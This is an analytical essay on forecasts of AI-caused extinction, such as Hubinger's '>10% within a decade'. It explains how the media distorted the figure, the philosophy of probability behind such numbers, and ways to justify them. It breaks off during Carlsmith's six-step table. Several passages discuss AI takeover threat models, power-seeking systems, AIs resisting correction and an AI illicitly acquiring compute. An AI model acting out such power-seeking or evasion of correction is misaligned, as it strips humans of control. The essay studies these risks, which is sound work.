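# Forecasts of AI catastrophe: whether a figure such as "10 percent by 2030" means anything, and how to judge those who give it

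## The 2026 warnings and what a 10 percent forecast asserts

A forecast of AI catastrophe is someone's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will kill everyone or do comparable, permanent harm, usually by some date. People who work on AI have shared such estimates for years under the informal name p(doom), often without giving a date or defining doom. The estimates range from well under 1 percent to nearly 100 percent. No AI system has yet caused such a disaster, so nobody can calculate the probability from past cases, and forecasters, philosophers and critics disagree about whether the numbers are informative at all. The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026, after two researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made their fears public.

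### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* reproduced a post in which he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Two days later Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views. His sentence has a deadline but no probability, and "could" is consistent with either a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance. It also describes what other people believe.

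The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend). He replied to Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." In a follow-up, which International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* also quoted, he rated the risk from current models as low. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out that the figure was Hubinger's own and not an official Anthropic estimate.

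Coxon did give a figure later, on TMZ Live on 11 September. According to TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026), he put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at 10 percent if AI companies "don't get things in check". That wording is TMZ's paraphrase, so the exact condition is uncertain. The time frame is clear enough, and is the same ten years that Hubinger used rather than the end of the decade.

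Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, spoke to the BBC's Newsnight a day or so after Hubinger's post. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the fullest account of the interview, quotes him as saying that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." Given the timing, he seems to have been commenting on a figure already in circulation rather than making a second, independent estimate. His remark probably adds some support for the figure, but less than an independent estimate would.

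### How ten years became four

Within days, some outlets had combined Coxon's deadline with Hubinger's number. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026), published on 10 September, a day before the TMZ interview, credited Coxon in its headline with a forecast he had not made, though the article correctly attributed the figure to Hubinger and gave the horizon as a decade. A columnist at The Irish Times wrote that there was a more than 10 percent chance that all humans would be killed by the time of the next football World Cup, in 2030, and attributed "that specific forecast" to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic, meaning Coxon. In the statements above, neither Coxon nor Hubinger had put 10 percent on extinction by 2030.

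Other changes were smaller. Maxwell's (2026) *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* kept the ten-year horizon but dropped Hubinger's "greater than", and its summary added "without proper safeguards", which made the forecast conditional. Accurate versions were available from the start. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gave the correct number, horizon and speaker on 9 September.

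These slips were easy to make because a forecast of this kind has four parts and a headline has room for about two. The parts are the event, the horizon (the date by which the event must have happened), the condition (what the forecaster assumes about the world in the meantime) and the number. Changing the event, the horizon or the condition produces a different forecast, even if the number is still 10 percent.

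### Which event, and under what condition

"Doom" can mean any of three events. Extinction means that no humans are left. Existential catastrophe means either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Global catastrophe means an event that kills a stated large share of humanity, in most surveys at least 10 percent. Extinction counts as both of the others, so nobody can consistently give it a higher probability than either of them. Each of the other two can happen without the other. A pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity and then ended would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, while a permanent seizure of power by AI systems that killed nobody would be the reverse.

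The choice of event can change the number substantially. In one study that The Irish Times cited, forecasters gave 2.1 percent to an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of the century and 0.38 percent to extinction. Published lists of p(doom) figures mostly ignore the difference. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* noted that some people mean extinction and others the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. It then listed estimates from Elon Musk (about 20 percent), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (10 to 25 percent, for a "catastrophic outcome") and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy (99.99 percent) without a time horizon for any of them. International Business Times wrongly described Hinton's, Hubinger's and Amodei's figures, along with the near-certainty of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, as "different numbers on the same claim". Amodei's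 figure covers civilizational catastrophe, and Yudkowsky's depends on a large condition, stated in the title of the book he wrote with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

People who try to answer the question carefully immediately notice how much it leaves undefined. When the podcaster Liron Shapira asked the streamer known as Destiny for his p(doom), Destiny asked what the event was, what the timeframe was and whether only doom caused by AI counted. Shapira conceded that doom is "a variable definition". Destiny then defined it as extinction from any cause within a hundred years and put the probability at less than 1 percent.

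A conditional forecast gives a probability that holds only if a stated condition is met. The clearest recent example comes from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback. He was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In three public lectures in November 2026, he argued that there is a high risk of an "AI takeover" within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth as humans do now, and that a person who wanted to stop them would have as little chance as one person against the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover could happen without those deaths, so he is forecasting an existential catastrophe rather than extinction.

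Christiano said that if developers built AI as quickly as they could and in the easiest way they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real probability is much lower, because he does not expect the world to take the very fastest route, but he thinks the risk "remains exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. He gave no figure for the unconditional risk. He used the three-year timeframe for "high risk", not for the coin flip, and added that much of the risk lies further out.

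To turn a conditional forecast into an overall one, a reader has to supply the missing probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of the all-out race is 30 percent, and that the chance of a takeover is 50 percent if the race happens and 10 percent if it doesn't. The overall probability of a takeover is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22 percent. Someone who accepted Christiano's 50 percent for the all-out race but thought the race unlikely could therefore arrive at an overall figure far below 50 percent. People tend to skip this step when they repeat the forecast. Rob Wiblin, the podcast host who introduced the lectures, put the risk at "perhaps as high as 50%" without "significant additional precautions", which is a weaker condition than building as fast as possible. A few lines later he spoke of driving the risk "down from 50%", as if 50 percent were the current overall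 risk.

Set side by side, the statements look like this:

| Statement | Event | Horizon | Condition | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon on X | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | None | None ("could") |
| Hubinger on X | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None | More than 10% |
| Coxon on TMZ Live (paraphrase) | Human extinction | Ten years | Companies do not get things in check | 10% |
| Hinton on Newsnight | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
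| Christiano's lectures | AI takeover | Not fixed | AI built as fast and as easily as possible | About 50% |
| The shortened headline | AI kills everyone | 2030 | None | 10% |

### What the horizon does to the number

The way to compare forecasts with different horizons is to convert each into a hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the rate *h* is the same every year, humanity gets through *T* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*T*. The chance *P* of the catastrophe happening within *T* years is therefore

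*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*, which rearranges to *h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*).

For a 10 percent chance of extinction over ten years, *h* is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of extinction between the posts of September 2026 and the end of 2030, roughly 4.3 years, is about 4.4 percent.

The shortened headline puts the whole 10 percent risk in those 4.3 years, which implies a risk of about 2.4 percent a year, more than double the original rate. If the higher rate continued until September 2036, the risk for the decade would be about 22 percent. If "by 2030" means before 2030 begins, the period is 3.3 years and the yearly risk is about 3.1 percent, three times the original.

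A constant rate is a simplification, and Hubinger almost certainly does not believe in one, since he thinks current models pose little risk and future ones a great deal. If the hazard is zero for two years and then level for the remaining eight, his 10 percent implies only about 3 percent by the end of 2030. If instead all the danger falls evenly within the first five years, because that is when AI systems begin to improve themselves, it implies almost 9 percent. Coxon told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic regard the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity", a remark repeated in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, which suggests an early peak. Hubinger's "greater than 10 percent" also sets no upper limit. His post does not rule out that he privately puts 10 percent on extinction by 2030, but he has not said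 so, and deriving that figure from what he did say requires further assumptions about timing.

The same conversion makes sense of Hinton's forecasts, which otherwise seem to drift. Madhyamam's *AI could pose an existential threat* reported that in 2024 he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within 30 years, or between 0.35 and 0.74 percent a year. The 10 percent in ten years that he called not unreasonable in 2026 implies a yearly risk 1.4 to 3 times as high, even though the headline figure is the same or lower. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reported that on another occasion he put 20 percent on catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, which is about 1.1 percent a year, though for a looser event. The decimals deserve little weight, since Hinton called those numbers "all just gut feelings".

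### What kind of number it is

Hubinger reported a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. One way to make this precise is through choices. A report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy explains in a footnote that thinking an event less than 10 percent probable means preferring to win a prize if a ten-sided die lands on a particular face over winning the same prize if the event occurs. By that test Hubinger should prefer the prize that depends on extinction, but nobody would be around to collect it, so his credence has to show up in other kinds of choices.

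A sincere credence can still be badly wrong. Credences are usually judged by calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10 percent chance, about one in ten of them happens. Forecasters with outstanding records, including good calibration on short-range questions, are known as superforecasters. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, so no single event can establish it. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe also thinks humanity will probably survive. Even if Hubinger's figure were exactly 10 percent and correct, there would be a 90 percent chance of people still being here in 2036.

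### Three complaints

Critics say that the September figures have no basis, that nobody can check them, and that the people who give them do not act on them.

Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that the number has no basis. Epidemiologists arguing about COVID had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms, he writes, whereas AI extinction "has nothing comparable". He accepts that a subjective probability can help a person compare and update beliefs, but he objects to publishing it because the public hears "10%" from a head of alignment science and assumes that data or a model lies behind it. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* is ruder, comparing the exercise to a late-night session in a dorm room. Some of the forecasters concede most of Gold's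 premise. Christiano told his audience that he has no quantitative model and no reference class (a set of past cases from which to take a base rate), and that any number is "an expression of someone's subjective opinion". The remaining dispute is whether informed judgement counts as a basis without a model or a reference class.

Tim Harford, writing in the *Financial Times*, questioned how such forecasts could be checked. The psychologist Philip Tetlock held experts accountable for their predictions by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford observed that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the forecast concerns the death of all humans. Survival to 2036 would do little to refute Hubinger, because his own figure makes it the more likely outcome, and extinction would leave no one to credit him.

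Critics who say that forecasters do not act on their numbers often challenge them to bet. One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten told a person who gave 25 percent to human-level AI by 2027 that he should accept odds of three to one, and offered to take the other side. Other critics ask why the worried do not trade on their views in financial markets. These critics suspect that the forecasts are not sincere. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that for some people such forecasts "might be a marketing strategy, at least in part". Coxon's conduct is mixed evidence of his sincerity. He gave up money by leaving Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, but he still holds equity in OpenAI.

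## Whether an event without precedent can have a probability

Gold's complaint that the September numbers have no basis raises the older question of what people mean by a probability. *Interpretations of Probability*, Alan Hájek's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys the main answers, three of which matter here. "10 percent" could describe how often something happens in repeated cases, how strongly the world tends towards an outcome, or how confident a person is.

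### Frequencies, tendencies and credences

On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in some group that turn out a certain way. In 1662, for example, the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. When there is only one case, the share can only be 0 or 100 percent. A coin tossed once lands heads either 0 or 100 percent of the time, however fair it is. The next ten years will also happen only once, so the frequency of extinction in them cannot be 10 percent. Richard von Mises, one of the main frequency theorists, accepted this kind of consequence, writing that the phrase "probability of death", applied to a single person, "has no meaning at all for us". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that von Mises defined probability through infinite sequences,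 so by his own theory the phrase has no meaning for a million people either.

A frequency theorist can instead imagine running the decade from September 2026 many times and counting the runs that end in extinction. But the theorist then has to decide what stays the same in each run. If every atom starts in the same place and the laws of physics are deterministic, all the runs end the same way. If some details can vary, the count depends on which ones vary and by how much, and nobody can observe the runs to get the count.

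The second reading treats probability as a physical tendency, or propensity. Karl Popper developed it partly to make sense of single events in quantum mechanics, such as the decay of a particular radium atom, which has an even chance of happening within 1,600 years. Some later versions apply directly to single occasions, so they allow a one-off extinction to have a probability. The world of 2026 might have a tendency of a certain strength to end up without people, but that strength is hard to find out. Physicists have a well-tested theory of radioactive decay and plenty of atoms to check it on, while no comparable theory covers AI companies, governments and machines that do not exist yet. The philosopher Donald Gillies objects to single-case propensities in general because nobody can test statements about them.

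That leaves credence, the kind of number Hubinger gave, which a person can have for any event they can have an opinion about. A credence can still be partly about tendencies. Someone who is 20 percent confident that the world has a 50 percent tendency towards extinction, and 80 percent confident that it has none, should have a credence in extinction of 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent, even though they think the real tendency is either 50 percent or zero.

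### Bets and coherence

Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and later Bruno de Finetti defined credence through betting. Your credence in an event is *p* if you would either buy or sell, at price *p*, a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A person with a credence of 10 percent regards $10 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100. The buyer gains $90 with probability 0.1 and loses $10 with probability 0.9, so the expected gain for both buyer and seller is zero (0.1 × 90 − 0.9 × 10 = 0).

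Measuring credence by betting works badly if taken literally, as Ramsey knew. Placing a bet can change your opinion, and some events would make the winnings worthless. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. A common repair is to ask what price a person would regard as fair, whether or not they would bet, and to count the payoff in utility (how much the outcome matters to the person) instead of money. Ramsey also thought that every decision is in a sense a bet. This idea is more helpful for extinction, because a credence of 10 percent can show up in what someone gives up now to lower the risk.

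The betting account also yields an argument that credences ought to obey the rules of probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example with two bets, adapted here to weather. Suppose someone has a credence of 51 percent that it will rain tomorrow and 51 percent that it won't. She will pay 51 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains, and the same for a ticket that returns $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells her both tickets collects $1.02 and pays out $1 whether or not it rains, so she loses 2 cents either way.

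Ramsey noted that anyone whose credences break the rules of probability is open to a trap of this kind, and John Kemeny proved in 1955 that anyone whose credences obey the rules is safe from it. Philosophers call credences that obey the rules coherent. James Joyce, a philosopher of probability, made a case for coherence without relying on money. He showed that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth however things turn out. The squared errors of the woman above add up to 0.5002 whether it rains or not. If she had put 50 percent on each side, they would have added up to 0.5.

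For a forecaster of AI catastrophe, coherence means that their credences in extinction and survival by 2036 add up to 100 percent, and that their credence in extinction by 2030 is no higher than their credence in extinction by 2036. Most Bayesians (people who treat probabilities as credences) add a rule for learning, called conditioning. Under this rule, when you become certain of a new fact, your credence in a claim becomes the one you previously held on the supposition that the fact was true.

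Coherence does not determine what probability a person should start with. One person can give extinction 0.1 percent and another 90 percent, and both are coherent as long as they give survival 99.9 percent and 10 percent respectively. The rules of probability also allow zero, although Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, a 2026 essay against p(doom) from a group that works on AI and philosophy, calls the investor Marc Andreessen's reported 0 percent "a logical impossibility". Some philosophers add a requirement, called regularity, that anything possible should get a probability above zero. A good reason for requiring this is that a person who starts at zero and learns by conditioning will stay at zero whatever the evidence.

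Coherence is to credences what consistency is to ordinary beliefs. A set of credences can be coherent and still absurd, just as a story can be consistent and entirely false.

### The argument from reference classes

An essay from Cosmos Institute argues that a probability tells us about something besides the speaker's state of mind only if it comes from a reference class of similar events. Human extinction by AI has no such class, so on this view someone who gives it a 15 percent chance has told us only about themselves. The essay adds that these numbers cannot be wrong, because a forecast of 30 percent is consistent with AI going well or badly.

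Few people would dispute that AI extinction has no close precedents, although forecasters do try looser ones. It is much more doubtful that a probability needs a reference class. Consider a man's chance of living to 80. He belongs to many groups, including non-smokers, philosophy professors and, in Hájek's example, professors with two vowels in their surname. The share of people who reach 80 is different in most of these groups, and even excellent records don't settle which share is his chance. Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this difficulty affects every interpretation of probability, not only the frequency reading.

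Both sides can use that result. Cosmos Institute uses it against people who fall back on credences. It asks whether AI extinction is a case of a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe befalling a species, or a change in the nature of intelligence, since each description suggests a different number. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan, 2023) makes the same point about medicine. A doctor who calls a patient's risk a credence still has to decide which facts about other patients should shape it. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks that calling a probability a credence settles the question.

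But if choosing a reference class is a problem for every probability, it can't distinguish meaningful probabilities from meaningless ones. Graunt had to choose too. His 36 in 100 was a figure for London, and a child in a rich household in a year without plague presumably had better odds. Followed strictly, the demand for a single correct reference class would rule out a surgeon's estimate of one patient's chances along with Hubinger's estimate of everyone's. Graunt's class was large, similar enough to next year's children and open to checking, all of which are matters of degree. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making predictions about many individuals at once helps to limit the problem statistically, though it leaves the single case unsolved. This can help an insurer but not a forecaster of extinction.

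The charge that the numbers cannot be wrong is also too strong. No single outcome refutes a probability between 0 and 1, including a 30 percent chance of rain, but outcomes can still favour one forecaster over another. Cosmos Institute maintains that no observation could settle a dispute between someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 95 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent. If the two agree on a deadline and humanity survives it, the first gave survival a 5 percent chance and the second gave it 50 percent, so the outcome favours the second by ten to one. Between 10 percent and 0.1 percent, survival favours the lower figure only slightly, by 99.9 to 90. The charge is therefore strongest against small probabilities and against any p(doom) with no date.

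### One-off events with useful odds

People also often give odds on unrepeatable events, and some of these odds are plainly better than others. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes this his central point in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He begins by imagining a team of experts who study whether people can land on Mars before 2050 and conclude, without a formal model, that it's very unlikely. They would also call reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then very unlikely, but they would mean something different each time. They could invent more phrases, or they could give percentages. Space agencies might plan differently at 5 percent and at 25 percent, but "unlikely" covers both.

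He then separates a probability from the amount of evidence behind it. A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that you suspect is biased if you have no idea which way. You know much more about the first coin, but the 50 percent describes only the balance between the outcomes, not how much you know. On this view, Gold is mistaken to think that stating a probability implies evidence, though he may well be right to fear that the public will hear it that way.

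Alexander's best example is Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters. Suppose they give a 17 percent chance that Joe Biden will be impeached. Although Biden's presidency happens only once, Alexander argues that 17 percent has properties that 38 percent lacks. The team's forecasts are well calibrated, other good forecasters would reach a similar figure, the team would revise it sensibly as news came in, and an oil trader who relied on it would do better over the long run than one who picked numbers at random. If somebody still denies that it is a real probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way. He estimates a 20 percent chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100.

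This is enough to defeat the claim that one-off events cannot have meaningful probabilities, but it gives much less support to the 20 percent figure. Nobody can yet check anyone's calibration on cases like AI extinction, no trader has profited from the figure, and other well-informed people don't arrive at similar ones. Forecasters can still revise the figure sensibly in response to news, but people disagree about whether the news should raise or lower it. Cosmos Institute argues roughly that a reputation for accuracy earned on short-range questions with many similar cases may not carry over to questions like this one.

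Alexander concedes that people should treat probabilities about AI as less firm than probabilities about Mars. He also claims that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 percent, and that people object only because they do know things, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. In the podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, the hosts of Increments attack his treatment of 50 percent and reject all five of his arguments, but they don't defend the frequency reading.

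Their view is strongly supported by a family of puzzles that the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. In one modern version, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If every length is equally likely, the chance that the next cube has a side shorter than half a foot is 1/2. But a side shorter than half a foot means a face smaller than a quarter of a square foot, and if every area is equally likely, the chance is 1/4. If every volume is equally likely, it is 1/8. Someone who knows nothing else about the cubes has no reason to prefer one of these answers. Likewise, if all outcomes are treated as equally likely, the chance of doom is 50 percent when the outcomes are "doom or no doom" and a third when they are "doom, stagnation or prosperity".

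### Meaningful numbers without agreement

A more careful sceptic can accept all of Alexander's points about language and one-off events, and even the whole Bayesian framework, and still argue that the chance of AI extinction is not canonical, even for a reasoner with perfect logic and unlimited computing power. A probability is canonical in this sense if reasonable people who start from different scientific assumptions would converge on it, given the available evidence. The chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, even if nobody has ever seen such an impact, because each night of telescope observations narrows down the orbit, and astronomers who began with different guesses end up with nearly the same figure.

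The argument begins with Bayes' theorem, under which the odds between two hypotheses after some evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence was on one hypothesis than on the other. In an invented case, a pessimist and an optimist agree that one of two models of AI must be right. The chance of extinction is 50 percent on the dangerous model and 1 percent on the safe one. The pessimist is 90 percent confident in the dangerous model and the optimist 10 percent, so the pessimist's overall chance of extinction is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1, or 45.1 percent, and the optimist's is 5.9 percent.

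If they find evidence that was 100 times more probable on the safe model, the pessimist's estimate drops to about 5 percent and the optimist's to about 1. The gap between them shrinks from 39 points to 4, roughly as telescope observations narrow disagreements about asteroids. But if the evidence was equally probable on both models, the likelihood ratio is 1 and neither should change their estimate. According to the sceptic, most of what we observe about AI is about equally probable on both. Another year without a catastrophe is little evidence either way, because pessimists who expect the danger to come from much more capable systems also predicted a quiet year.

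The result then depends on where the two people started. One standard way to set starting points for an ideal reasoner is to write each hypothesis as a computer program and halve its weight for every extra bit of length, so that simpler hypotheses count for more. But the length depends on the programming language. An AI seizing control might take very few lines to describe in a language built around agents pursuing goals, and a great many in one built around markets and institutions. A theorem of algorithmic information theory limits this difference. A translation program of fixed length turns any program in one language into a program in the other, so the two lengths can't differ by more than the length of the translator, but the translator can be long. If the dangerous model is 10 bits shorter than the safe one in the pessimist's language and 10 bits longer in the optimist's, they start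 at about 1,000 to 1 in opposite directions. Evidence that favours the safe model by 8 to 1 then leaves their overall figures at almost 50 percent and 1 percent, the two ends of the available range.

Evidence can also increase disagreement. Suppose a new AI system finds a large number of security flaws in widely used software. The pessimist sees a dangerous ability arriving early, while the optimist sees defenders getting the tool they needed. If each such event changes the gap between them by one bit, and 30 percent of events widen it while the rest narrow it, a gap of 10 bits takes an average of 25 events to close. The average rises to 100 events if 45 percent widen the gap and 500 if 49 percent do, and if more than half widen it, the gap tends to grow.

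Another part of the argument is that the event is hard to define. No observation at any date can confirm that a loss of control is permanent, because people might still recover later. Anyone counting simulated futures therefore has to choose a cut-off date, and two people who choose different dates are calculating the probabilities of different events. This is a problem for forecasts of existential catastrophe in the broad sense, but it hardly affects Hubinger's forecast, which is about extinction.

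The mathematics proves that the starting points decide the answer if the evidence does not distinguish between the models. Whether it does is an empirical question, and some evidence seems to. Researchers can test, for example, whether more capable AI systems resist correction or whether bad behaviour learned in one task spreads to others, and pessimists and optimists often expect different results. The sceptic can reply that either side can patch its model to fit the result and keep its verdict on extinction. But patches make a model longer, which should reduce its weight somewhat, and anyone can patch a model of asteroids in the same way. A theory that gravity will hold until next Tuesday and then stop fits every observation so far. Astronomers ignore it because they share a way of describing the world in which it looks contrived. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap met a general version of this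 problem when he tried to make probability a branch of logic, because how strongly evidence supported a hypothesis depended on the language he used to state it.

So the difference from asteroids seems to be one of degree, and it depends on how much tested theory the experts share. People who study AI currently share little. Cosmos Institute compares them to cardiologists who read the same scans and put one patient's risk of heart failure at anything from 0.1 to 99 percent. The comparison suggests that nobody should treat any one estimate as a measurement. It doesn't show that the estimates are meaningless, because the doctors would still be disagreeing about something real. The gap could narrow if rival forecasters agreed beforehand on an observable warning sign, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing power, and on whether it should raise or lower each of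 their estimates.

### Meaningful, justified, calibrated, useful

Much of the dispute comes from confusing four properties that a probability can have. A probability is meaningful if it refers to a definite event and commits the forecaster to something, such as which of two bets to prefer. "More than 10 percent within the next decade" passes that test, and a p(doom) with no event and no date mostly fails it. A probability is justified if the forecaster's evidence and reasoning support it. Some philosophers think that a body of evidence supports exactly one credence, a view known as the Uniqueness Thesis, and others think that it can support several. The argument about canonical probabilities is about how far credences can differ and still be supported by the evidence on AI catastrophe.

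Calibration and justification can each occur without the other. Someone who assigns 50 percent to yes and 50 percent to no on every yes-or-no question will be perfectly calibrated, even if they know nothing about the subject, because exactly half of those answers come true. A doctor who relies in good faith on a fraudulent drug trial may have justified credences that are badly calibrated.

A probability is useful if it improves somebody's decision, so its usefulness depends on the decision as much as on the number. If a precaution is worth taking at any risk above 1 percent, two people who put the risk at 5 and 45 percent have no reason to disagree about taking it, and a rough range would serve them as well as a single figure.

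Gold's objection is about justification. Alexander's reply is mostly about meaning and usefulness, and its evidence of calibration comes from other kinds of question. Cosmos Institute infers that such forecasts are meaningless because there is no way to check their calibration, which doesn't follow. Hubinger's number has a meaning, and whether it is justified depends on what it is based on.

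## Where the number comes from: past cases, step-by-step models and judgement

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that there are basically three ways to justify a forecast. A forecaster can count similar past cases (induction), calculate from a model of how things work (deduction), or offer their own judgement (a subjective probability). Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these can support a figure for AI extinction. In a new preface to the essay, republished in October 2026, they wrote that the latest estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024.

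They do not oppose forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, and the two largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities. But they think these particular numbers have too weak a basis to guide public policy.

### Counting past cases

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is perfect, but they think some are better than others. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to future ones. For car accidents, the choice of data might change the estimate by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to match with past cases. A Greek exit from the euro would have had no precedent, but Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster could class it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction resembles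 past events far less than a Greek exit would have.

The extinctions of other species are the most literal comparison, and humanity's own survival limits how dangerous the past can have been. A 10 percent chance of extinction per decade is equivalent to a constant rate of about 1.05 percent a year. At that rate, humanity would have had about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. It has lasted far longer, so it can't have faced a danger that great throughout its history. But no species has died out by building something more intelligent than itself, and we can't measure a new danger from a record that ends before it arrives.

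Large disasters are a second source of data. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, a blog post, counts 11 events that killed 1 percent of the world's population within a decade. These events help in forecasting disasters of about that size, but using them to estimate the chance of human extinction requires extrapolation. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, shows how badly such extrapolation can fail. Researchers had catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the death tolls followed a power law, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. Extending this pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years.

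titotal advises readers not to take that number very seriously. The trend holds over three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation adds another seven. If the line bends down even slightly, the answer could be a thousand times lower. Its slope also varied a lot over the 50 years, and across seven orders of magnitude, raising the exponent by one makes the event ten million times rarer. A similar count of deaths caused by AI would probably give a tiny number too, but it would describe the AI systems of the past.

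The industrial revolution is a precedent for how far a new technology can change an economy, and it makes the idea that AI could transform society less strange. It is little help in judging whether AI would stay under human control, because industrial machines could not form plans of their own.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most mental work. To his knowledge, nobody had tried this before. He looked for benchmarks for both extinction and AI taking over the resources humans now control, which meant combining yearly risks with the risks of one-off events. His starting probability for AI control of those resources ranged from 5 to 60 percent depending on the class, with averages of about 16 to 26 percent.

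Narayanan and Kapoor object that classes like these provide no evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it, which are the main things in doubt. This is a good reason not to take a percentage straight from any of them. The objection is weaker against Freitas-Groff, who offered his figures as a starting point and encouraged readers to adjust them. Still, the method can give 3 in a billion for one route to extinction and 60 percent for an AI takeover, so the result depends almost entirely on who chooses the class.

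### Calculating from a model

Deduction works when people understand a process well enough to calculate its results. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes puts the chance of catching a thief at exactly two-thirds, because he knows that the man is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Asteroids are a real example. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can model how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. Data from nuclear tests, plus some physics, help them estimate how large an impact must be to darken the skies and ruin world agriculture. This is also extrapolation, but it is based on much better theory than the line through the terrorist attacks.

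For AI, the unknowns are technical progress and the behaviour of institutions. Several researchers have tried to predict how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it must do about as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those assumptions much shakier than the ones about asteroids. Even if the assumptions were right, they would only help to estimate when AGI will arrive, not how likely we are to lose control of it.

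A reader who replied to the essay raised another difficulty, which is that AI risk has no baseline independent of what people do. Astronomers can calculate the danger from an asteroid first and then ask how much deflection would help, because its path doesn't depend on human actions. But people build AI, and companies try to make it controllable as part of making a product that sells.

### Six steps to catastrophe

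Carlsmith (2021) addressed loss of control directly in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He was then working at Open Philanthropy, and Hubinger and Christiano commented on his drafts. The report covers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. He divided the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

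| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
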